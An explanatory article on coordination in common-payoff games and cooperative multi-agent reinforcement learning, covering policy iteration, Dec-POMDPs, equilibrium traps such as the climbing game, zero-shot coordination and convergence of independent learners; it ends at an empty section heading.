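# Coordinating AI agents that share one payoff: why common-payoff games are hard and how policy iteration is adapted to them

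## What is a common-payoff game, and what does it mean to act without a central controller?

A common-payoff game models several decision makers, called agents, who all receive the same reward for their joint actions, so no agent can gain at the others' expense. The agents can still do badly because each must choose its own action, often using information the others lack. Economists study this problem as team theory, control engineers as decentralised control, and machine-learning researchers as cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. Many methods for computing good behaviour adapt policy iteration, a standard single-agent method that alternates between calculating the value of the current behaviour and switching to actions that do better.

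*Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, 2020) illustrates the model with two hikers, Alice and Bob, who lose each other on the way up a mountain and have no phone signal. Each can walk back to the car or carry on to the summit. Their shared payoff is 1 if they meet at the car, 2 if they meet at the summit, where they also get the view, and 0 if they miss each other.

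| | Bob: car | Bob: summit |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: car | 1 | 0 |
| Alice: summit | 0 | 2 |

One number per cell is enough, because whatever Alice gets, Bob gets too. That is all "common payoff" means.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for each thing it may have observed. The hikers have observed nothing useful, so a policy here is just a choice, or the odds of each choice. A joint policy is one policy for each agent, taken together. If Alice heads for the car with probability $p$ and Bob with probability $q$, their joint policy has the expected payoff

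$$u(p,q) = 1\cdot pq + 2\cdot(1-p)(1-q).$$

Because the joint policy is a product of individual policies, the hikers' random choices are independent. If each tosses a fair coin, they get 0.75 on average. To get 1.5, they would have to go to the car together half the time and to the summit together the other half, which requires a single coin that both can see. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the difference as one call to a random number generator for the whole team instead of one call per agent. A shared coin would not help a team that plans well, because the average of 1 and 2 is never better than 2. For the same reason, there is always a best joint policy that involves no randomness.

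An optimal joint policy has the highest expected payoff of any joint policy. The hikers' only optimal joint policy is for both to go to the summit. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy. Both going to the summit is a Nash equilibrium. Both going to the car is also one, because if only one hiker goes elsewhere, the payoff drops from 1 to 0.

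Every optimal joint policy in a common-payoff game is a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could raise its own payoff by switching, it would raise everybody's, so the joint policy would not have been optimal. When agents' interests conflict, the joint policy that is best for the group may not be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by testifying against the other, whatever the other does. So both testify and serve two years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent. Sharing the payoff removes that conflict, but the agents still have to coordinate their choices.

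### Policy iteration with one agent

Policy iteration comes from the study of Markov decision processes, the standard model of one agent acting over time. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability $p(s',r\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

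The value $v_\pi(s)$ of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. Values obey the Bellman equation,

$$v_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s',r}p(s',r\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r+\gamma v_\pi(s')\bigr],$$

which says that a state is worth the next reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the agent lands. With a fixed policy this gives one linear equation per state, so a computer can simply solve them. That is the evaluation step. The improvement step looks one move ahead. For each state and action it computes

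$$q_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s',r}p(s',r\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r+\gamma v_\pi(s')\bigr],$$

the worth of taking $a$ once and then going back to $\pi$, and it makes the action with the highest number the new policy's choice in that state. The usual word for this is greedy. Then evaluation starts again.

Garrido-Merchán's running example is a corridor small enough to solve by hand. It has three cells: left, middle and right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, no other move gives a reward, and $\gamma=0.9$. The agent therefore has decisions to make only in the left and middle cells. In this example, it starts with the worst policy, which is to always go left, even in the left cell, where it bumps into a wall.

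| Current policy | Value of left cell | Value of middle cell | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| left cell: go left; middle cell: go left | 0 | 0 | middle cell: go right (0.8 against 0) |
| left cell: go left; middle cell: go right | 0 | 0.9756 | left cell: go right (0.7024 against 0) |
| left cell: go right; middle cell: go right | 0.8566 | 0.9756 | none |

The 0.9756 comes from the Bellman equation for the middle cell, $v = 0.8\cdot 1 + 0.2\cdot 0.9\,v$, which gives $v = 0.8/0.82$. In the first round, the choice in the left cell doesn't change because the middle cell next to it still has a value of zero. The effect of the reward reaches one cell further back each round. In the last row, turning back would be worth only 0.7710 in the left cell and 0.7924 in the middle, so the routine stops with an optimal policy.

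Why can a round never make things worse? Sutton and Barto give the argument in *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. Suppose the new policy $\pi'$ satisfies $q_\pi(s,\pi'(s))\ge v_\pi(s)$ in every state. Greedy choice guarantees this, because the old action was among the candidates. Then following $\pi'$ for one step and $\pi$ afterwards loses nothing. The same inequality holds at the next state, so following $\pi'$ for two steps before going back loses nothing either. Extend this step by step and the return to $\pi$ recedes forever, leaving

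$$v_{\pi'}(s)\ge v_\pi(s)\quad\text{for every } s.$$

If a round doesn't improve the value of any state, then every state satisfies $v(s)=\max_a\sum_{s',r}p(s',r\mid s,a)[r+\gamma v(s')]$, and only the values of an optimal policy satisfy this equation. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and each round before the last strictly improves the policy, so the routine must finish.

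Approximate policy iteration estimates the values or the improvements, for example from sampled play or with a neural network, so the inequality is only as reliable as those estimates. The exact version also assumes that the probabilities $p$ stay the same when the policy changes. This is true for an agent alone in a corridor, but when an agent has teammates, $p$ depends partly on what they do.

### Several agents, each with its own view

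The standard model of a team with one shared reward and separate partial observations is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a tuple $\langle \mathcal I,\mathcal S,\{\mathcal A_i\},T,R,\{\mathcal O_i\},O,\mathcal H,\gamma\rangle$, with these parts:

- $\mathcal I$ is the set of agents and $\mathcal S$ the set of states of the world, with a starting distribution $b_0$.
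- $\mathcal A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. A joint action $\mathbf a$ has one entry per agent.
- $T(s,\mathbf a,s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf a$ takes the world from $s$ to $s'$.
- $R(s,\mathbf a)$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- $\mathcal O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ may receive, and $O(\mathbf a,s',\mathbf o)$ is the probability of each combination $\mathbf o$ of observations.
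- $\mathcal H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ the discount factor.

In each step, all agents act at once, the team earns $R(s,\mathbf a)$, the world moves to its next state, and each agent receives its own observation. In general, no agent sees the state or what the others observed. The hikers' game is about the smallest case, with one state, one step and nothing to observe.

Since a single observation may say little, an agent should remember. Its information state, written $h_i$ for agent $i$, is everything it has observed and done so far: its first action, the observation that followed, its second action, and so on up to the present step. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action in each information state. The joint policy is then a product,

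$$\pi(\mathbf a\mid \mathbf h)=\prod_{i}\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i),$$

and an optimal joint policy is one whose expected total reward from the start is the highest that any such product can reach.

That product is precisely what acting without a central controller means. Amato points out that a team under central control, with all observations pooled, has the same tuple. The difference is in which policies are allowed. A central controller may let every agent's action depend on $\mathbf h$, the information states of the whole team, while under decentralised execution agent $i$'s action depends on $h_i$ alone. This distinction matters only when agents have private information. If everyone can see the full state, each agent can follow its own part of a centrally computed plan, and the team acts exactly as the controller would have.

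Another of Sokota's examples, a casino game, shows how much they can differ. A dealer flips a fair coin. On heads, the dealer hides the prize under the right-hand hat. On tails, the dealer hides it under the left-hand hat and offers Alice the chance to call the game off, for a payoff of 0. If the game is still on, Bob picks a hat without knowing how the coin fell or whether Alice had an offer. The pair's payoff is 1 if he finds the prize and -2 if he doesn't.

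A controller who knew everything Alice knows would win 1 every time, but Alice and Bob acting separately can average at most 0.5. They achieve this if Alice always calls the game off on tails and Bob always picks the right-hand hat. Bob can then infer that the coin came up heads whenever the game is on. If Alice plays on when the coin is tails, the pair loses 0.5 on average whichever hat Bob picks. If she calls the game off on tails but Bob picks the left-hand hat, they lose 1.

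Bob has a single information state, "the game is still on". Picking the right-hand hat there is worth 1 if Alice's policy is to call the game off on tails, and −0.5 if her policy is to play on. So Bob cannot evaluate his situation without knowing Alice's policy, and she cannot evaluate hers without knowing his. Hidden states are less of a problem for a single agent, because policy iteration can run on the agent's histories instead of on states. With two agents, each one's Bellman equation depends on the other's policy. One could search over whole joint policies instead, but their number grows explosively with the length of the game.

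### Where the policies come from

Decentralised execution does not specify how the agents obtained their policies. People conflate several quite different ways of obtaining them, which causes a good deal of confusion about what an algorithm guarantees.

Sokota considers a setting in which one designer computes all the agents' policies together and the agents then execute them separately. The designer has an exact simulator of the game and can pool any information while computing the policies, but at run time each agent can use only its own information state. Sokota notes that this is less a strategic problem than an optimisation problem whose solution must be a joint policy. Machine learning researchers call this centralised training for decentralised execution, and Amato describes it as the most common approach in the field. Arbitrary conventions do no harm in this setting. For example,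 Alice and Bob can agree over breakfast that anyone who gets lost goes to the summit, and this works because they both know the agreement.

Agents that learn separately do not plan together beforehand. Each runs its own learning algorithm on its own actions and observations plus the shared reward, and treats the others as part of its environment. Amato calls this decentralised training and execution and observes that it makes the fewest assumptions, since any single-agent method will run, though it may not work. Garrido-Merchán stresses that treating the others as part of the environment is correct only while their policies stay fixed. The proof of policy improvement needs that premise, which fails when the others are learning too. In practice, the distinction between separate learning and joint computation can blur, since researchers often run separate learners side by side in one simulator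 and then deploy the resulting pair. Those agents have already adapted to each other during training.

Some agents must coordinate with partners they never trained with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from different firms meeting in traffic. The firms may agree beforehand on a learning rule, but not on the policies it produces, and the cars get no time to adapt to each other. This is called zero-shot coordination. Ad hoc teamwork, a related problem, drops the assumption that partners follow an agreed learning rule, and usually lets an agent learn its partners' habits during play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a coordination failure with a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. One training run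 settles on "always pick green" and another on "always pick purple". Players from the same run always match, but a player from one run paired with a player from the other scores nothing.

A guarantee that holds in one of these situations may not hold in another. Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers, in which two players earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the last pays 0.9. If the players' policies are computed together, any of the nine is optimal and choosing the 0.9 lever is a mistake. Strangers have no way to tell the nine apart, so if each picks one of them, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11, while the 0.9 lever gives them a reliable 0.9. In the experiment, agents that trained with copies of themselves reached 1.0 in training but failed with independently trained partners. Hu and colleagues' method trains each agent against a partner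 whose actions carry randomly shuffled labels, wherever shuffling leaves the game unchanged. Those agents scored 0.9 both in training and with independently trained partners.

It can get worse than low scores. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, start from this common-payoff game, with one player choosing the row and the other the column:

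$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1\\ -2 & 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

An algorithm that provably finds an optimal joint policy will return either "both choose 1" or "both choose 2", for a payoff of 2. If a player following one solution is paired with a player following the other, the payoff is −2. In a large population split evenly between the two solutions, random pairs get an average payoff of 0. The third action yields 1 whatever the other player does, so it is the better choice with a stranger, even though the algorithm's proof of optimality is correct. For a team that can plan together, the third action yields only half the payoff they could have had.

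To measure this, researchers compare self-play, the score of agents that trained together, with cross-play, the score after swapping partners between training runs. The runs usually differ only in their random seed, so the swapped partners are still fairly similar. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this makes the test too easy by building 22 variants of the shuffled-label method and keeping the 11 that played competently. In the cooperative card game Yokai, partners from the same variant averaged 4.89 and partners from different variants averaged 4.85, a negligible difference. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one game and partners trained with variants of the same method.

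Forkel and colleagues prove that if training includes a large enough bonus for keeping actions random, an idealised version of the learning process reaches the same joint policy from every starting point. Separately trained agents are then always compatible, but the policy they share may still earn a low payoff. In the card game Hanabi, a bonus well above the usual size gave the best cross-play between independent runs reported at the time. In Yokai, however, a bonus large enough to make every run agree produced a policy that played extremely badly.

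## Why do agents that want the same thing settle on bad outcomes?

Agents that always play with the same teammates can still end up with a poor joint policy. Suppose Alice and Bob, the hikers, are in the habit of returning to the car whenever they lose each other. They get a payoff of 1 each time. Both would prefer the 2 they would get for meeting at the summit, but a hiker who goes there alone gets 0.

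Such a habit can last because Nash equilibrium is a weak condition. Every optimal joint policy is an equilibrium, because a switch that helped one agent would help them all, but not every equilibrium is optimal. An equilibrium only has to be at least as good as the joint policies that differ from it in a single agent's part, while an optimal joint policy has to be at least as good as every other. If two agents have ten actions each, checking whether a joint action is an equilibrium means comparing it with 18 alternatives instead of all 99.

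The other 81 can be better by any margin. Garrido-Merchán proves this with a small penalty game, in which $K$ and $P$ are positive numbers:

| | Partner: action 0 | Partner: action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: action 0 | 0 | −P |
| Agent: action 1 | −P | K |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to choose action 0, because an agent that switches alone lowers the payoff from 0 to $-P$. The optimal payoff is higher by $K$, which can be arbitrarily large. Sokota makes the same point by changing the hikers' payoffs. If meeting at the car were worth $-10^{10}$ and missing each other were worth $-10^{10}-1$, going to the car together would still be an equilibrium.

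### The hikers' third equilibrium

Besides the equilibria at the car and at the summit, the hikers' original game has a third, which involves randomness. Suppose Bob goes to the car with probability $q$. Alice then expects $q$ if she goes to the car and $2(1-q)$ if she goes to the summit. These are equal when $q=2/3$, and at that point nothing she does changes her payoff. If she also goes to the car with probability 2/3, Bob is in the same position. Neither can improve alone, so this is an equilibrium, with an average payoff of

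$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13\cdot 2=\tfrac23,$$

which is even worse than always going to the car.

This equilibrium is fragile, though. If Alice changes her probability of going to the car by $d_A$ and Bob changes his by $d_B$, the payoff becomes $\tfrac23+3\,d_A d_B$. If only one of them changes, the payoff stays the same. If both become more likely to go to the car, or both become more likely to go to the summit, the payoff rises, and it keeps rising as they continue in that direction until they reach one of the other two equilibria. The mixed equilibrium therefore marks the point where each agent's best choice switches. If Alice thinks Bob will go to the car with a probability above 2/3, she should go there too. Otherwise she should go to the summit.

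### When is the better action worth the risk?

The penalty game has a similar border. If an agent's partner chooses action 1 with probability $q$, then action 1 is worth $qK-(1-q)P$ and action 0 is worth $-qP$. Action 1 is better when

$$qK-(1-q)P>-qP,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{P}{K+2P}.$$

With $K=10$ and $P=100$, the threshold is $100/210$, or about 0.48. An agent that thinks its partner is less likely than that to try action 1 should stick with action 0, even though both agents would prefer the payoff of 10.

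Game theorists call an equilibrium payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibria do. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to take either one. That action is the safer choice when players don't know what to expect from each other.

The two criteria agree in the penalty game, although Garrido-Merchán describes them as conflicting. In the formula above, the border $P/(K+2P)$ approaches one half as the penalty grows, but stays below it for every positive $K$. Against a partner who tosses a fair coin, both actions run the same risk of a mismatch, so action 1 earns $K/2$ more on average than action 0. The equilibrium worth $K$ is therefore also the risk-dominant one.

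The criteria do conflict in the stag hunt, a game in which the players' payoffs can differ. Suppose each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 3 for hunting a hare whatever the other does, and 0 for hunting the stag alone. Against a partner who chooses by coin toss, hunting the stag yields 2 on average and hunting a hare yields 3. Garrido-Merchán calculates that in a stag hunt with equilibria worth 4 and 3, one noisy learning rule settles on the equilibrium worth 3 with probability 0.99995 as the noise fades.

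In the penalty game, then, agents without any expectations should find the good equilibrium, but those already playing action 0 have a harder time. Suppose $K=10$, $P=100$, and each agent independently tries action 1 in one round out of ten. Both try it together in 1% of rounds, and only one does in 18%, so the pair loses an average of 17.9 a round while experimenting. An agent that tracks its average payoff for each action will get −89 for action 1 and −10 for action 0. These averages are accurate, so an agent that chooses the action with the higher average will keep playing action 0.

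### Why safe actions look better than they are

Adding a third action can mislead even agents that start with no habits. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a game with actions A, B and C. Two agents get 3 if both take A, −6 if only one does, and 0 for any combination of B and C. This is the penalty game with $K=3$ and $P=6$, so A is worth trying if the partner takes it with probability above $6/15$, or 2/5. A partner choosing at random would take A half the time if there were two actions, which is enough, but takes it only a third of the time when there are three, and both agents conclude that A is a bad idea.

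The problem gets worse as the number of actions grows. If there are $m$ actions and all but the good one behave like action 0, a random partner takes the good one with probability $1/m$, which is below the border when $P>K/(m-2)$. With three actions, the penalty has to exceed the prize to mislead the agents, but with ten, a penalty just over an eighth of the prize is enough.

Researchers call this pull towards actions that do well with a poor partner relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as a preference for a worse equilibrium because its actions are better when matched with arbitrary actions by the others. They point out that it requires at least three actions per agent, and suggest that this is why it seldom showed up in the small test problems that researchers had been using. It doesn't require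 penalties. In their example, the worst that can happen is a payoff of 0:

$$\begin{bmatrix}10&0&0\\0&5&6\\0&6&7\end{bmatrix}$$

Against a random partner, the three actions average 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33, so both agents favour the third and get 7 instead of 10.

The best-known test of this kind is the climbing game, from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). One agent chooses the row and the other chooses the column. Each average in the margins is an action's expected payoff against a partner who chooses at random.

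| | Column: first | Column: second | Column: third | Row agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row: first | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Row: second | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Row: third | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Column agent's average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

Each agent does best on average with its third action, so the pair starts with a payoff of 5. This is not an equilibrium, unlike the 7 in Wei and Luke's example, because the row agent can raise the payoff to 6 by switching to its second action while the column agent stays with its third. The column agent's best response is its own second action, which raises the payoff to 7. Any switch by one agent alone would now lower the payoff, by 37 points if the switch is to the first action, so both agents stay at their second actions, 4 points below the best outcome.

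Claus and Boutilier saw this sequence when they let two learning agents play the game repeatedly. Both agents began with their third action, then one moved to its second action, and the other followed much later. Some of their learners knew only their own actions and rewards. Others also watched their partner and kept an estimate for every joint action, but they did not do much better. In another of their games, agents of this second kind had learned all the payoffs, which was enough to show that a better joint action existed. They still stayed where they were, because each responded only to what its partner was currently doing.

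The starting point matters more. If the agents take turns making their best response, six of the nine possible starting cells lead to 7 and only three lead to 11. In those three, the agent that moves second starts on its first action. The agents can also get from 7 to 11 without passing through a −30 cell. The column agent switches to its third action (payoff 6), the row agent switches to its third (5), the column agent switches to its first (0), and the row agent switches to its first (11). Only the last step raises the payoff, so an agent that accepts only improvements would never take the first step.

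The safe third action also raises the confidence an agent needs before it tries for the payoff of 11. Suppose the row agent is sure that its partner will choose either the first or the second action. Without the third action, the row agent should choose its own first action whenever it gives the partner's first action a probability above 0.47. Because the third action guarantees a payoff of 0 in this situation, that probability must instead be above 0.73.

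Whether the agents climb at all after the first pull depends on the payoffs around the safe action. Garrido-Merchán gives a similar game:

$$\begin{bmatrix}10&-20&0\\-20&6&0\\0&0&4\end{bmatrix}$$

Here too, only the third action has a positive average payoff against a partner who acts at random. But the outcome with a payoff of 4 is an equilibrium, so agents that settle on it stay there, even though it is the worst of the three equilibria in which neither agent randomizes.

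The climbing game has remained difficult for methods that train neural networks. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) turned it into a game of 25 rounds, with a maximum total of 275. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), two standard methods scored 175, or 7 a round, and a third scored 150. A method designed to discount the damage from a partner's mistakes scored the full 275. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game to test whether algorithms can escape a local optimum.

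A single planner could solve any of these games by picking the largest of the nine payoffs and telling each agent what to do. Agents that choose for themselves can settle on a worse outcome because of how they choose, whether they adjust to each other one at a time or judge each action by its average payoff.

### When several outcomes are equally good

Agents can also fail to coordinate when there is no bad equilibrium to attract them. In a game with two actions that pays 10 if the agents match and 0 if they don't, each action averages 5 against a partner who picks at random. The agents therefore have no reason to prefer either action, and they may reasonably pick different ones.

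With enough practice, agents usually learn to choose the same action. In Claus and Boutilier's 100 trials of this game, the learners soon settled on one action in about half the trials and on the other in the rest. An early run of luck makes one action look slightly better to an agent. It then chooses that action more often, which gives its partner a reason to do the same. Agents that have only one attempt can't learn this way, and will choose different actions half the time.

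Having several optima is harmless if the agents can mix them freely. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, explain the difference with another of Claus and Boutilier's games, a penalty game with three actions:

$$\begin{bmatrix}10&0&k\\0&2&0\\k&0&10\end{bmatrix}$$

If $k=10$, all four corners have the same payoff, so any combination of first and third actions is optimal and the agents don't need to agree on which to play. If $k$ is lower, only two corners are optimal, and agents that aim for different ones get $k$. Matignon and colleagues call such optima incompatible.

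When $k$ is far below zero, this game combines both traps. Against a random partner, an outer action averages $(10+k)/3$ and the middle one averages 2/3, so the safe middle action looks better whenever $k$ is below −8. Claus and Boutilier report that with $k=-100$ their learners were virtually certain to settle on the middle payoff of 2, and that they reached 10 more often as $k$ got closer to 0. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* reports results that fit this calculation, with the standard methods earning 10 a round at $k=0$ but only 2 at −25 and every larger penalty tried.

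A method that avoids one trap can lead agents into the other. Some learning algorithms for these games judge each action roughly by the best payoff it might bring instead of the average. In the climbing game, this leads both agents to the actions that pay 11. In the three-action penalty game, both outer actions score 10, so the agents have no way to choose between them. If each agent then picks one at random with $k=-100$, they average −45, far worse than the 2 they would get if both chose the safe action.

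Garrido-Merchán points out that a common-payoff game with a fully visible state becomes an ordinary single-agent problem if you treat the joint action as a single choice. Solving that problem gives the right value, 10 in this case, but two joint actions achieve it. To settle on the same one, separate agents also need a shared rule for breaking ties or a random number they can all see.

### What can conventions, focal points and communication fix?

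A convention is a rule that agents follow because they expect each other to follow it. Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* discusses both conventions that a designer imposes, called social laws, and coordination that agents learn. A designer might number the agents and their actions, then have everyone choose the optimal joint action in which agent 1's action has the lowest number. If several qualify, they choose the one in which agent 2's action has the lowest number. This rule requires no communication during play and works for any number of optimal joint actions.

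The tie-breaking rule requires the agents to use the same numbering and to agree on which joint actions are optimal. They can easily disagree about which are optimal when they estimate payoffs from experience. Suppose two joint actions are both worth 10, but one agent estimates them at 10.1 and 9.9 and the other at 9.9 and 10.1. Neither agent sees a tie, so neither uses the rule, and each plays its part of a different joint action.

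A convention can also preserve a bad outcome. Any equilibrium can serve as a convention, including "if we get lost, go back to the car". A bad convention lasts, like a good one, because no agent gains by breaking it alone. To replace it, the agents need to switch together. They may also meet partners with other conventions.

Focal points can help agents coordinate when they never agreed on a rule. A focal point, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that stands out to everyone, often for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. If one of ten otherwise identical doors is red, two strangers trying to pick the same door will probably both pick the red one. A unique best payoff can also stand out, as the summit does for the hikers. But this depends on the agents noticing the same features and expecting each other to act on them. An agent that sees only its own average rewards has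 no such features to notice, and even the 11 in the climbing game doesn't stand out to it.

Communication is the most direct remedy. If Alice could phone Bob and say "summit", they would both go there. She has no reason to lie because they share the payoff, and once he believes her, he has no reason to go anywhere else. A message can also get agents out of a bad equilibrium by letting them change their actions at the same time.

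However, a message helps only if it is likely enough to arrive. Suppose two agents are stuck on action 0 in the penalty game with $K=10$ and $P=100$. One sends the message "switch to action 1 now" and then switches. If the message gets through with probability $r$, their expected payoff is $10r-100(1-r)$, which beats their current payoff of 0 only if $r$ is above about 0.91. Sokota adds that a team may have to do without communication because the devices cost more than they are worth or create a security risk, or because messages may be late.

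Agents that can't reliably coordinate can still take this into account when they plan. Boutilier, in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, observes that a coordination problem makes the value of a situation hard to estimate. His method expands the state of the world to include the state of the coordination mechanism, such as whether the agents have already settled on a joint action. The agents can then plan with a realistic estimate of that value.

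For example, suppose a team can either take a safe job that gives a reward of 6 a round or play the matching game, which gives 10 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The agents have no convention, so they choose at random until they match and then repeat the actions that worked. A planner that assumed perfect coordination would always choose the matching game. That would be a mistake for a single round, because the game is worth only 5 on average. Over two rounds, the game is worth 12.5 on average and the safe job 12, so the agents should play. The longer they play, the less the early mismatches matter, provided that both can tell from the reward when they have matched.

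## Can agents that learn separately find the best joint behaviour?

Agents that learn separately can find the best joint policy, but the methods that guarantee it tend either to be very slow or to let the agents share something, such as a random number or a one-bit message. The ordinary approach, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and ignores the others, may never settle on a joint policy, or may settle on a poor equilibrium.

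### Why the target keeps moving

The single-agent algorithm that researchers most often use here is Q-learning. An agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$, it moves the estimate a little towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

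The step size $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. When an agent acts alone in a finite Markov decision process, these estimates converge to the values of an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks $\eta$ at a suitable rate.

In independent Q-learning, every member of the team runs this rule on its own actions. Suppose all of them can see the state. From agent $i$'s side, the probability of reaching $s'$ is then

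$$p_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}T(s,\mathbf a,s')\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents. The teammates' policies are inside the formula, so $p_i$ changes whenever they learn something. The expected reward changes too. Researchers call this non-stationarity. An agent's estimates may describe quite accurately a team that no longer exists.

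Policy iteration has the same problem, as Sokota shows with a game called evasion. Alice and Bob share a house with two rooms. They get 1 if they choose different rooms and 0 if they choose the same one. Both start in the left room, and in each round both switch to the best response to the other's current room. They therefore move together between the two rooms and get 0 every time.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Payoff | Best response for each |
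|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | left | 0 | go right |
| 1 | right | right | 0 | go left |
| 2 | left | left | 0 | go right |

This repeats forever. Each person's calculation would be correct if the other kept the same policy, but both update their policies every round. As a result, Alice and Bob always get a payoff of 0, whereas two people choosing by coin toss would average 0.5.

The cycle ends at once if only one of Alice and Bob moves at a time. It also ends if each sometimes stays put instead of moving. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) uses this second remedy, called inertia, against the same kind of cycle. If Alice and Bob each stay put with probability $\lambda$, exactly one of them moves with probability $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda=1/2$ this probability is $1/2$, so they take two rounds on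 average to reach different rooms, where neither wants to move.

Agents that learn from experience seldom cycle this neatly, because their random exploration breaks the symmetry. A more common problem is stale data. Methods that train neural networks usually store past experience and learn from random samples of it, which stabilises training. Old experience stays valid for a single agent because the environment hasn't changed, but in a team it reflects how teammates used to behave. Sokota describes two remedies. The first weights old experience by the probability that teammates would act the same way now, divided by the probability when it was stored. If Bob went left with probability 0.8 then and would do so with probability 0.2 now, the experience gets a quarter of its original weight. The second adds the episode number and the current exploration rate to the network's input, so that the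 network can distinguish old experience from new.

Exploration also causes confusion, because when Bob tries a random action and the payoff drops, Alice may blame her own. In simplified action decoding, another method Sokota describes, the acting agent tells its teammates during training which action it would have taken if it hadn't been exploring, so they can discount the random one. After training nobody explores, so teammates can get the same information from the action itself.

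### What a proof of convergence is worth

One way to make separate learning settle down is to let the agents' estimates change much faster than their policies, so that each agent has time to learn what its teammates are doing before they change. *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (2022) proves that a procedure of this type converges to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1. The proof covers Markov potential games, which include common-payoff games with a visible state, but it doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium will be a good one.

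Zhang, Balim and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a rate for another method, decentralised softmax policy gradient. In each round $k$, agent $i$ multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that grows with the action's value:

$$\pi_i^{k}(a_i\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_i^{k-1}(a_i\mid s)\,\exp\!\Bigl(\tfrac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,\bar Q_i(s,a_i)\Bigr).$$

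Here $\bar Q_i$ is the value of the action averaged over what the teammates currently do. The measure of success is the largest gain any agent could get by changing only its own policy. With exact values and updates, the average square of this gain after $K$ rounds is at most proportional to $n/K$ for $n$ agents.

In the climbing game, if both agents start with random play and take small steps, $\bar Q_i$ begins as each action's average payoff against a random partner, so they follow the same path as Claus and Boutilier's learners and stop at a payoff of 7. The gap is then zero, so the theorem holds even though the team is 4 points short of the best payoff.

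The rate also depends on the agents being able to represent the policies that the formula produces. When an action is a number, such as a steering angle, most implementations replace the exact policy with a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues built a game in which this replacement usually keeps the team from reaching the best state. Each agent picks a number, and the reward is slightly higher near −0.5 and near 0.5 than in between. Numbers near −0.5 also give the agent a small chance, at most 0.5%, of success, and the team reaches the best state only if all its agents succeed at once. An exact policy can develop two peaks and keep trying both sides, but a bell curve centred on 0 has only one peak and narrows until the agent hardly ever tries numbers away from 0. For the step and batch sizes they analyse, and assuming accurate estimates of everything the agents have already come across, a team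 of $n$ agents reaches the best state with probability at most $0.45^n$, which is under 2% for five agents and about 0.03% for ten.

In a two-agent experiment, unrestricted policies found the high reward, while policies restricted to bell curves kept earning close to zero. The proposed remedy represents each policy with a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use, which can produce a distribution with several peaks. It improved results on a range of standard tasks with continuous actions. But trying more actions only helps if the agents judge those actions correctly, and agents in the climbing game misjudge them.

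### Giving more weight to good results

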